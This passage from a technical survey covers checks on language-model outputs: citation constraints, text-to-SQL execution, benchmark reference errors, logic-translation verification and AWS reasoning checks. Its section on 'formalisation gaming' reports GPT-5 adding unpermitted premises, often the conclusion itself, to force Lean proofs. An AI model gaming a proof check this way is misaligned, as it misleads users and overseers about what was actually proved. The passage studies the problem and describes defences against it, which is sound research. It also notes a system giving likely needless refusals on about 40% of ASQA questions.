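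The restricted instructions changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the placeholder from that of the limit on sources. They were also only a prompt, and GPT-4o mini failed to mark two of the traps. A decoding constraint on identifiers would have made the fabricated references impossible, but without a placeholder the models would have had to cite from four unsuitable papers. Jha and colleagues did not test that combination. Their scoring would not have detected the likely result, because it checks whether a cited paper is in the permitted set, not whether it supports the sentence.

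In FullCite, a model that fails to produce a valid citation starts again, up to three times, with more random sampling on each attempt. If every attempt fails, the system returns "Cannot answer using provided documents." This happened for about 40% of the questions in ASQA. Some of these refusals were probably unnecessary. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that the documents may have lacked explicit evidence, but they had already filtered out documents without it. Because a failure to follow the format triggers this message, the reader can't tell whether the source actually lacks the answer.

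A builder can make abstention part of the grammar instead:

```
sentence = text " (" identifier ")." | "The report does not state this."
```

Every sentence must either have a valid citation or be the fixed statement. As with a field that may hold `null`, the constraint doesn't determine which of the two the model writes. The rule applies to each sentence separately, so an answer can report that UK revenue grew by 4 million, cite P3, and use the fixed statement in place of a reason.

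## Answering through a database query or a program

The sales table contains no growth rates, so a system that can only copy figures can't calculate how much European revenue grew. In another design, the model writes a database query or a short program, and an executor runs it. When the model writes in SQL, the standard language for database queries, researchers call the task text-to-SQL.

### From the question to the result

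Suppose the company keeps its revenue figures, in millions, in a database table called `sales`:

| region | rev_2024 | rev_2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK | 40 | 46 |
| UK | 10 | 14 |

A typical system answers a question in five steps:

1. It gives the model the question and the structure of the database: the tables, their columns, the type of each column, and the keys that link one table to another. Short descriptions, such as "revenue in millions", usually help.
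2. The model writes a query. A grammar can restrict it to valid SQL.
3. A program checks that the query parses, uses only tables and columns that exist, and reads data without changing any.
4. The database runs the query. If it returns an error, the system can pass the message back to the model for another attempt.
5. The system displays the result together with the query.

*TAHOE*, a 2026 paper on text-to-SQL, divides failures into syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, and semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Only syntax errors trigger the retry in step 4. To detect a semantic error, someone has to know the right answer or check the query by hand.

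### What execution guarantees

Let P be the program that the model wrote, D the data at the moment it ran, and E(P, D) what the executor returned. The system guarantees that the displayed result r satisfies

r = E(P, D).

This holds whatever the model does, because the model never writes r and so can't swap two digits or make a mistake in a division. But the equation doesn't include the user's question. It guarantees only that r is what this program returns on this data, not that r answers the question.

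The usual assumptions about correct code and unaltered output apply here too. Reproducing the result later requires the query and the data as they stood at the time. Some queries can return different results even on the same data, for example if they use today's date or request one row without specifying an order.

Displaying the query shows what the guarantee covers. The statement "This query returned 15" is faithful by construction, but "European revenue grew by 15%" is faithful only if the query computes the growth of European revenue. A reader who doesn't know SQL can't check whether it does.

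### Two valid queries for one question

The user asked how much European revenue grew. A model that takes Europe to exclude the UK could write:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (SUM(rev_2025) - SUM(rev_2024)) / SUM(rev_2024)
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'Europe without the UK';
```

The database adds up one row for each year and returns (46 − 40) / 40, or 15%. A model that includes the UK would change only the last line:

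```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (SUM(rev_2025) - SUM(rev_2024)) / SUM(rev_2024)
FROM sales
WHERE region IN ('Europe without the UK', 'UK');
```

This query adds up two rows for each year and returns (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. Both queries run without error, and both results are correct for the query that produced them.

No query on this table can return the 9% in the annual report. That figure measures organic growth, and the table doesn't record which businesses the company bought or sold. If the user meant organic growth, 15% and 20% are both wrong answers, and the system should reply that the database doesn't hold the figure.

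Models often make such a choice without telling the user. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 204 requests that each left one choice open. The prompt told them to include a query for any other reading the request supported. Depending on the model, they returned both readings in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute both when asked for each separately. A system therefore needs its own way to detect a wrong or incomplete reading.

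### What "faithful" meant in program-aided reasoning

Leaving the calculation to a program became popular in 2022. Until then, researchers mostly used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes its reasoning in prose and does the arithmetic itself. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a Python program instead and ran it with an ordinary interpreter. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 65.6% of a set of school maths problems when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote programs. When the researchers replaced a number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, the rate fell to 23.1% with prose but only to 61.2% with programs.

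They examined 25 cases to see whether the large numbers had disrupted the model's reasoning or only its arithmetic. In 16 of them, the model's prose reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the error was in the arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method and reported an average gain of about 12% over chain-of-thought on eight sets of maths and finance questions.

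The interpreter prevents calculation errors, but the model still writes the program, which can be wrong. One example in *PAL* lists furniture, fridges and vegetables and asks for the number of vegetables. The model writes a list of the vegetables with their quantities, and the interpreter adds them up. If the model left out the two onions, the interpreter would return 5 instead of 7. The model could also copy a quantity incorrectly. A database query is safer in this respect because the executor reads the values from the table.

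Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, called their version of the method "faithful-by-construction". A model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from the chain. "Faithful" means that the chain produced the answer, whereas a plausible prose explanation can have little to do with how the model reached its answer. This sense is closer to reliance than to faithfulness to a source. If the model misstates the problem, the answer is wrong even though the chain faithfully explains how it was computed.

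*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in the same way, states this condition in its claim that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Modern models are much better at arithmetic than Codex was, but the condition still applies to any system that executes a program written by a model.

### Queries that run and return the wrong number

**Duplicated rows.** A join combines rows from two tables when the rows share a value. Suppose a table of offices lists three in the UK and one in the rest of Europe. If a query joins `sales` to this table by region before adding up revenue, it counts the UK figures three times. Revenue then appears to grow from 70 to 88 million, or 25.7%, instead of 20%. Xu and colleagues found a larger distortion in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a certain kind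 of transaction. The benchmark's own query counts joined rows and returns 2,260, but only 55 different accounts had made one.

**Missing values.** SQL marks a missing value as `NULL`, and `SUM` skips it. If the UK figure for 2024 is missing, the second query compares 60 million with 40 million and returns growth of 50%. A query for regions that are `NOT IN` a list of closed regions returns no rows if the list contains a single `NULL`. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a benchmark for Oracle databases, includes this trap. It also notes that Oracle, unlike other major systems, treats an empty string as missing, so a query can change meaning when a company moves its data to another system.

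A model can write a query with the wrong filter. For example, when a user asks about UK revenue, the model might filter for regions whose name contains "UK". This also matches "Europe without the UK", so the query returns revenue growth of 20% instead of 40%. A query can also lack a filter it needs, such as one that excludes cancelled orders.

**Time boundaries.** Suppose the company stores each sale with its date and time, and a query selects sales between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Many databases treat the second date as midnight at the start of 31 December, so the query omits sales made later that day. If UK customers placed orders worth 1 million that afternoon, the total is 13 million instead of 14 million.

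**Mixed units.** If the UK row is in pounds and the other row is in euros, `SUM` still adds 14 to 46 and returns 60. The total is meaningless, but the database can't detect this because it stores the numbers without their units.

A query can filter on the wrong column. One BIRD question asks for schools in Riverside, and "in Riverside" could plausibly refer to the district, city or county column. According to Xu and colleagues, filtering on the district column returns six rows, the city column seven and the county column 60.

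A query can also use the right rows and columns but combine them incorrectly. Revenue grew by 15% in one region and 40% in the other, so a query that averages the two rates returns 27.5%, although total revenue grew by 20%. Xu and colleagues mention an influential economic study in which a similar choice mattered. The study reported average growth of −0.1% a year for countries with high public debt. With corrected data and equal weight for each year instead of each country, the figure was 2.2%.

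The frequency of each error depends on the database. *UniQL* (2026) compared failures across several varieties of SQL and found that wrong values and filters, together with wrong tables and columns, dominated in most of them. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) found that faulty query logic was the largest class on a set of complex business questions, at 27% of errors.

### What types, constraints and definitions can block

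A database can enforce some rules itself. Each column has a type, such as number or date, and a constraint can require values to be present, unique or from a fixed list. Companies can also add a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes this layer as a formal mapping from business concepts to the tables that store the data. The layer contains an agreed definition of each metric and limits which joins and filters a query may use.

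| Error | What types and constraints can block | What a semantic layer can block |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rows | Accidental duplicates in a table, but not several genuine offices per region | Duplication in any join that it builds correctly |
| Missing values | Empty cells, although staff may enter 0 instead | Totals for incomplete periods |
| Wrong filter | Misspelled regions, if the column accepts only a fixed list | Omission of a filter that belongs to the metric |
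| Time boundary | The midnight error, if the column stores dates without times | Wrong start and end dates for periods that it defines |
| Mixed units | Rows in another currency, if the table records the currency | Addition of amounts before conversion |
| Wrong column | Only confusions between incompatible types | Access to misleading columns, but not the choice of the wrong metric |

In the running example, the layer could define "European revenue" as including the UK. The definition would then come from the company's data team rather than the model, and the system would always return 20%. A user who meant Europe without the UK would still get the wrong answer. If the layer has no metric for organic growth, a request for it can produce an error message instead of a number.

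Whether the layer guarantees anything depends on how the system uses it. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish a layer that builds the query in code from a document that only describes the definitions to the model. In their test of 100 questions about retail data, the document raised the accuracy of three models from between 45.5% and 50.5% to about 68%. The models still got almost a third of the questions wrong, because nothing forced them to apply the definitions.

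In the stricter form, the model chooses metrics and categories, and code writes the SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared this with direct text-to-SQL on 11 questions about insurance data, each run 20 times. The semantic layer could not handle some of the questions until they added three tables to the data model. It then answered 98.2% of runs correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% for direct SQL. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which makes the layer, and 11 questions is a small sample. Their claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong, because a model that chooses the wrong metric will receive a correct value for that metric.

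*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes how a compiler can take over more of the work of writing a query. In the insurance database, one table links people to policies, and a code marks each person as the holder, the selling agent or the underwriter. A query that doesn't filter on this code mixes up these roles. The model chooses "policies sold by an agent" from a list, and the compiler adds the filter. It also totals each amount separately before joining tables, which prevents duplicated rows, and refuses requests that it can't handle safely.

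Ai ran 38 questions three times each. The system answered 37 of them correctly on all three runs, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL directly. It refused once and never gave a wrong answer, while the other model gave 29 wrong answers. The comparison favours the system because it had business definitions that the other model lacked, and because Ai developed the compiler while inspecting the benchmark. Ai states that the method is "not a proof of business correctness", since the model can still choose the wrong option from the list.

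### Benchmark scores and the audit of January 2026

Researchers usually score text-to-SQL by comparing the results of the model's query with those of a reference query written by a person. *Can LLM Already Serve as a Database Interface?* (Li et al., 2023) introduced the BIRD benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored 54.89% and people scored 92.96%. Google's specialised system has since reached 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all now have newer models.

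Scores have risen faster on Spider 2.0, which uses large business databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. When *Spider 2.0* appeared, an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of its tasks. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% on the Spider 2.0-Snow version, the third-highest score. The paper says the main remaining challenge is the risk of fitting the semantic layer to the test questions. The system around the model matters a great deal, since a simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark.

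These scores are only as good as the reference queries. In January 2026, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, published an audit of Spider 2.0-Snow and BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions. It had three stages:

1. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries on each database and wrote a report on each example.
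2. Two of the researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements.
3. They looked for the same kinds of error in other examples from the same databases, and included errors from an earlier audit of BIRD by the company Arcwise.

Jin and colleagues found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries (62.8%). A shorter version of their paper gives 66.1% for the Spider examples. The Spider queries date from August 2025, and the benchmark's team has updated them since, so the error rate may no longer apply.

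Many of the errors match the silent errors above. Four Spider queries cut off the last day of a period at midnight, and four others counted duplicated rows. In a BIRD question about Formula 1, the reference query sorts lap times stored as text, so an 11-minute lap would rank as faster than a two-minute one. But not every flagged example has a wrong query. About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples involved an ambiguous question or an unclear output format.

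To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved up or down by nine places. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap places. But sampling noise is unlikely to account for a gain of 19 points on largely the same questions.

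### What faulty references do to claims of accuracy

A faulty reference can lower a score by marking a right answer as wrong, or raise it by marking a wrong answer as right. Once the references were corrected, CHESS's score rose, mainly because the original references had caused its correct queries to be marked wrong. In five cases, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system lost points on two of these questions because it had made the same mistake. Reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with the annotators, and the two kinds of error may not cancel out.

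Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues identified 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that lead to different answers. On these questions, the four models scored 25% against the official references and 57% when either reading counted as correct. One question asks for the tallest superhero, but two are tied. BIRD's query returns only one of them, so an answer that lists both counts as wrong.

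A wrong query can also pass when the reference query is correct, because two different queries may happen to return the same result on the test database. In the running example, a query without a `WHERE` line returns 20%, as does the query that names both European regions. Their results differ only once the company adds a row for Asia. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to search for such cases, constructing small databases on which the model's query and the reference return different results.

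These problems carry over to statistical guarantees. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a system that writes 50 queries per question and abstains if too few agree. The system sets the agreement threshold on a sample of questions with known answers, so that it should answer at most 10% of new questions incorrectly. The benchmark decides which answers count as wrong by comparing results on a single database. When two SQL experts judged the answers without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, the rate of wrong answers was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query.

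A published score is therefore weak evidence about a system's error rate on a company's own database. The execution guarantee still holds, because it doesn't depend on a reference answer.

### Putting the result into words

The first query returns 15.0. If the model then writes the answer, it can introduce new errors. "European revenue grew by 15%" omits the exclusion of the UK, "Revenue grew by 15 million" changes the unit, and "Organic growth was 15%" changes the measure. The executor's guarantee doesn't cover these sentences, because the model wrote them after the query ran.

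Models seem to be good at describing their own queries. In tests by Xu and colleagues, when a model stated how it had interpreted a request, the statement matched its SQL in 99% to 100% of responses, according to a model judge. However, the models wrote these statements together with the query, without seeing a result, so the tests don't measure how accurately they report results.

*Logic-LM* allows either a model or a set of rules to turn the solver's output into prose. With rules, a builder can use a template:

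`Revenue in [regions] grew by [growth]%, from [start] to [end] million.`

A program fills in the regions from the query's filter and the three numbers from its result, so the query has to return the two totals as well as the growth rate. The sentence is then guaranteed to match the query, provided the template describes that type of query correctly. The builder also has to provide a different verb for when revenue falls and a sentence for reporting missing values.

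Templates work best when the system allows a limited set of queries, as a semantic layer does, because each metric can have its own wording. For free-form SQL, no program can reliably produce a natural sentence for every possible query. The system can instead show the result as a table with the query beside it, or the model can write the sentence with a pointer to the result, as in SymGen. The pointer protects the number but not the words around it.

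For the user's question, a system with templates could run both queries and add management's sentence as a quotation:

- Revenue in Europe without the UK grew by 15%, from 40 to 46 million.
- Revenue in Europe with the UK grew by 20%, from 50 to 60 million.
- The annual report states: "Organic growth in Europe was 9%."

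## Checking that the query or formula says what was asked

A system can show 15% and 20% side by side only if its builder has noticed that "Europe" can be read two ways. Most errors in translating to a query or formula produce no warning, and an error can be as small as an arrow pointing the wrong way.

Suppose the company has the rule "A regional team receives a bonus only if its revenue grew by at least 20%." UK revenue grew by 40%, and a user asks whether the UK team receives a bonus. A model translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language in which → means "if ... then", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The right translation is

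∀r (Bonus(r) → Growth(r) ≥ 20).

Under this formula, any team with a bonus must have reached 20%. A model that takes "only if" to mean "if" writes the implication backwards:

∀r (Growth(r) ≥ 20 → Bonus(r)).

A theorem prover derives from the reversed rule and the growth figure that the UK team receives a bonus. A proof checker accepts the proof because every step follows. But the rule as written doesn't settle whether the team receives a bonus, since there may be other conditions, such as a profit target. The proof shows only that the team would receive a bonus if every team with 20% growth did.

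| Team | Growth | Rule as written | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 40% | Undetermined | Bonus |
| Europe without the UK | 15% | No bonus | Undetermined |

People also reverse implications. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) includes this mistake in a list of translation errors that draws on an earlier analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students.

### What a proof checker can compare

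A proof checker receives formal premises, a conclusion and a proof, but not the English sentence that was translated. Adding the sentence would not by itself let the checker verify the translation, because it would need a formula for the sentence's meaning, and producing that formula means translating the sentence again.

Clark and Katz (2026) define this requirement in *FOL-Proof*. Let N be the sentence, φ the model's formula, and M(N) the set of formulas that express readings a person could accept. Then φ is faithful if it is equivalent to some formula in M(N), meaning that the two are true in exactly the same situations. A program can often test whether two formulas are equivalent, but nobody can give it a complete M(N) for ordinary English. Even a complete M(N) would not settle which reading this user had in mind. For example, many people say "only if" when they mean "if and only if",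 and on that reading the UK team does get its bonus.

A result that looks right is also no evidence that the query or formula matches what was asked. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) considered pairs of translations into formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a set of formulas true. In each pair, one translation is equivalent to a reference formula and the other is not, but the solver returns the same verdict for both. A score based only on the verdict therefore cannot tell them apart.

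They also measured how well several methods separate correct translations from wrong ones, using 950 translations of 197 problems. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The solver's verdict scored 0.500, a vote among five translations 0.863, and a model trained for this task 0.961. Some test problems had appeared in the training data, but without them the trained model still scored 0.955. All these scores treat the reference formula as correct, so a verifier trained on references that misrepresent a problem would learn the same mistake.

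### Five ways to check a translation

Asking the user is the only check that consults their intention directly. The question is easier to answer when it describes a concrete case, such as "If a team's revenue grew by 40%, does it always receive a bonus?" Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a checking service that supplies material for such questions. According to the AWS technical reference page *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, the service can return competing translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ.

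A system can ask the user only about an ambiguity it has detected. If every translation reverses "only if", the translations agree and the system has no reason to ask. Asking about every ambiguity isn't practical. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A sensible rule is to ask only when the readings lead to different answers.

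Another check translates the formula back into words. If a model does this, two errors can cancel out. A model that confuses "if" with "only if" may reverse the formula for an "only if" sentence, then describe the reversed formula with "only if", which reproduces the original sentence. Some systems then translate the description into a formula again and compare the two formulas. This comparison leaves out the original sentence, so a wrong formula passes if the model describes it accurately. Clark and Katz tested this on simple rules from a benchmark called ProofWriter, using correct formulas and copies with one deliberate error. With a small model, the check accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the altered ones.

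Comparing the description with the original sentence, clause by clause, works better on short sentences. On one benchmark it accepted 98% of correct formulas and rejected 98% of altered ones, but on longer sentences the rates fell to 59% and 68%. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a failed round trip to identify which translation went wrong, then repairs only that one.

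A program can also produce the description from fixed templates. It would render the reversed rule as "If a team's revenue grew by at least 20%, then the team receives a bonus," and a reader who knows the correct rule could spot the error. A template can't hide an error by accidentally correcting it in the description, but it prints the names the model chose. If the model has filled `Growth` with organic growth, the word "growth" still appears in the description, which looks right.

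A system can also collect several translations and use a solver to test whether they are equivalent. This catches errors that one model makes and the others don't, and it reveals ambiguities that the models interpret differently. *SymDiag* (2026) produces two encodings of each reasoning step and treats a large divergence as a sign of ambiguity or a failed translation. The comparison can't detect a misreading that all the models share. Models trained on similar text may well share misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

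Small cases with known answers can expose a shared misreading, provided the answers come from someone who knows the rule. For Europe without the UK, that person expects "no bonus", but the reversed rule returns "undetermined". If the model had the direction right but wrote "more than 20%" instead of "at least 20%", both teams in the table would still get the expected result. Only a team with growth of exactly 20% would reveal the error, because the correct rule would return "undetermined" and the wrong one "no bonus".

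In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, the model generates example cases, and a solver checks whether the general formula conflicts with them. But if the model misinterprets a rule as giving every team with 20% growth a bonus, its examples will contain the same error, and the check can miss it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a workflow for proving properties of programs, includes a review in which the user can look for such errors in the tests and translations. It also warns against calling the result end-to-end verification, because the workflow does not formally confirm every translation.

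The remaining option is to limit users to fixed forms, such as "[team] receives a bonus only if [condition]", which a program can translate without a model. The translation always follows the published definition of each form, but it is still wrong if a user writes "only if" and means "if and only if". Quansah and Bonnah (2026) note in *NeuroNL2LTL* that templates are more reliable but can express less. As a compromise, they use a model to translate free text into an intermediate form, then a fixed mapping that preserves the form's structure to convert it into temporal logic, which describes the order of events. As with a semantic layer, the model can still choose the wrong intermediate form.

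### FOL-Proof

Clark and Katz's system, published in November 2026, applies fixed rules to check a model's translation instead of producing one. FOL-Proof works in four steps:

1. A parser checks that the model's formula is well formed.
2. A grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand analyses the sentence. Another program lists the possible scopes of words such as "every", "some" and "not".
3. Fixed rules convert each analysis into a formula.
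4. A solver searches for a situation in which the model's formula and a derived formula differ in truth. If there is none, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation.

"Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. FOL-Proof derives both formulas and accepts either. It rejects a translation only after searching all the analyses its rules can convert and finding no match. FOL-Proof abstains if the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time.

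For one test, Clark and Katz generated sentences with seven to ten predicates (properties or relations) and had three small open models translate them. Of the 3,000 translations, 1,288 were malformed, 1,020 were well formed but wrong, and 692 matched the reference. The same three models then served as judges.

| Method | Correct translations accepted | Incorrect translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
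| Mistral-7B as judge | 97.8% | 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 96.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Check for well-formed formulas only | 100% | 55.8% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 99.6% |

A parser alone did better than any of the judges. Mistral-7B wrongly accepted 2,198 translations, at least 1,178 of which were not valid formulas. These judges have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

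FOL-Proof gave a verdict on all 3,000 translations and disagreed with the reference on ten. In five of these, it accepted a legitimate reading that the reference left out, such as reading "Some girl saw every boy" to mean that each boy was seen by a girl, possibly a different girl for each. In the other five, it accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". On another benchmark, it accepted "not every A is B" for "As are not B" 42 times. The grammar permits these readings, but speakers rarely intend them. Clark and Katz say that certification assumes every derived reading is acceptable, and that assumption failed in these cases.

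The near-perfect scores also depend on the kind of English tested. The sentences came from a controlled grammar, and the researchers prepared separate conversion rules for each benchmark, with help from a language model. The rules do not cover words such as "may" and "must", most relative clauses, or pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. Even for ProofWriter's simple sentences, FOL-Proof returned no verdict for 22% of the correct reference translations.

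Abstentions add up when a question depends on several sentences. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. Every answer it gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5% of questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on a second benchmark and 70.2% on a third.

They also sent 500 rejected translations back to a model. After up to three attempts, FOL-Proof certified 4.8% of them when the model was told only that its formula had failed, and 22.8% when it was given a short diagnosis. The rate rose to 62.6% when the model was also given formulas that FOL-Proof would accept. The model can then copy an accepted formula, so the certificate confirms that the formula is a permitted reading of the sentence but is weaker evidence that it is the intended one.

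### Whether models bend the premises to get a proof

A model under pressure to produce a proof could change the premises until the proof works. Kim and colleagues call this formalisation gaming. Their definition covers any unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful one would not, whatever the model intended. In the bonus example, a model could add "the UK team receives a bonus" as a premise, drop the growth condition so that every team gets one, or introduce two contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows.

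In one study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean, a language with an automatic proof checker, and prove them there. In some runs, the model had to prove that the conclusion was true and, separately, that it was false. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. When told to prove a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. On the larger of the two problem sets, excluding eight faulty problems, both proofs succeeded in at most four cases.

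The researchers then split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs despite this instruction. In 59 of the 105 cases that a model judge classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. These additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in the first.

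One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 kept the two statements distinct, could not derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion itself as a premise, but then reported "uncertain" as its answer. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial.

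A builder can rule out added premises by having the program store the premises after the first stage and reject any proof that uses others. A solver can also check the premises for contradictions. Neither measure catches DeepSeek-R1's error, because its premises were consistent and never changed. The model judge missed it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers may also rest on unfaithful translations they did not detect. Both models are now out of date, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

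### Replaying a witness at the source

Some answers come with evidence that makes the translation almost irrelevant. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) develops this idea for questions about computer programs. Kirsch's system translates a program through several formal languages, ending with one that a solver can handle. Language models wrote all the code and most of the paper, and no human checked either for semantic correctness, but Lean has checked the proofs of the paper's central theorems.

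For each translation, the system can run a test. Let p be the original program and T(p) its translation. I runs the original, J runs the translation, and Λ converts the second result back into the terms of the first. π keeps only the details that the translation promises to preserve, such as the values in memory. The translation is faithful for p if

π(I(p)) = π(Λ(J(T(p)))).

Both routes must give the same result. In one failure, the original program halted after jumping to an address with no instruction, while the translated program kept running. The test identified the step and the detail that differed.

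Each translation also gets a grade based on the evidence that it is faithful. The lowest grade guarantees nothing. The next guarantees only that the translation is reproducible, the third that it was faithful on the programs tested, and the highest that it is faithful on every program it covers. A chain of translations gets the grade of its weakest step, although testing every step on a particular program can raise the grade for that program. If two independently built chains agree, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way. Kirsch reports that two chains in his own system once failed together because they shared a component.

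Suppose a user asks whether the variable x can ever equal 42 at a certain point in a program. If the solver reports an input that makes this happen, the system converts that input back and runs the original program with it. If x equals 42 at that point, the input is a witness that the answer is yes, even if every translator and the solver were faulty. The user has to trust only the software that runs the program and checks the result. A faulty translation can still cause the system to miss a witness.

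If the solver reports that no input works, there is no input to replay. Kirsch's theorem for this case requires much more: every translation must be faithful for all inputs, the question must concern only details that the translations preserve, and the formula given to the solver must represent the program on every possible input. The solver's verdict also needs a separately checked certificate or agreement from other solvers. Tests on sample inputs make these conditions more plausible but do not prove them.

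The same difference appears in the sales table. If the answer is that at least one region grew by more than 30%, with the UK given as the example, a reader can confirm it from two cells, 10 and 14, without reading the query. If the answer is that no region shrank, the reader has to check every region or trust that the query covered them all.

Kirsch's replay relies on a source language with exact rules for what each program does. English has no such rules, so a person has to judge whether a witness fits the original sentence, which is usually easier than judging a formula.

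### Commercial automated-reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service, tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, language models first turn a policy document into formal rules and variables, which the company can review. For each answer, several models then translate the conversation into premises, such as "the employee has worked here for 18 months", and claims, such as "the employee is eligible for parental leave". A solver compares these with the rules and returns VALID if the claims follow, INVALID if they contradict the rules, and SATISFIABLE if they could be true or false.

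According to the documentation, translation "may contain errors", but validation is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree, so it can be 1.0 even when all the models make the same mistake.

AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* page defines VALID to mean that the claims are "definitively true", with "no possible alternative interpretations". The concepts page contradicts this by limiting the result to the parts of the text that the models translated. In its example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may come back as VALID if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so a builder should check the lists of untranslated premises and claims before displaying a "verified" mark.

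An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS paper on the service, give an example that a reader can replay. A park charges seniors $37.50 in the low season, before discounts and tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds a counterexample in which the visitor buys 15 credits for $9:

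- Using credits limits the senior discount to 25%, so the fee falls to $28.125. A $10 processing charge raises it to $38.125.
- The credits cover $15, which leaves $23.125 to pay in cash.
- With the $9 for the credits and 10% tax, the total is $35.34.

Anyone can check this against the park's written policy, so the objection to the chatbot's answer doesn't depend on the translation. A VALID result can't be checked this way, because it means that no case is a counterexample under the translated rules.

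The paper also reports "soundness" above 99%, which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. This differs from the usual meaning in logic, where a sound system derives only what follows from its premises. In their test, the service made 1,689 decisions using policy rules that no human had reviewed. It approved 179 answers, of which ten were wrong.

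| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness" | 1 − 10 / 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Approvals that were right | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |
| Valid answers approved | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |

About one in 18 approvals is wrong, although only about one in 170 requests leads to a false approval. An and colleagues use the second rate to measure soundness because it is the one their customers want to know. They acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention.

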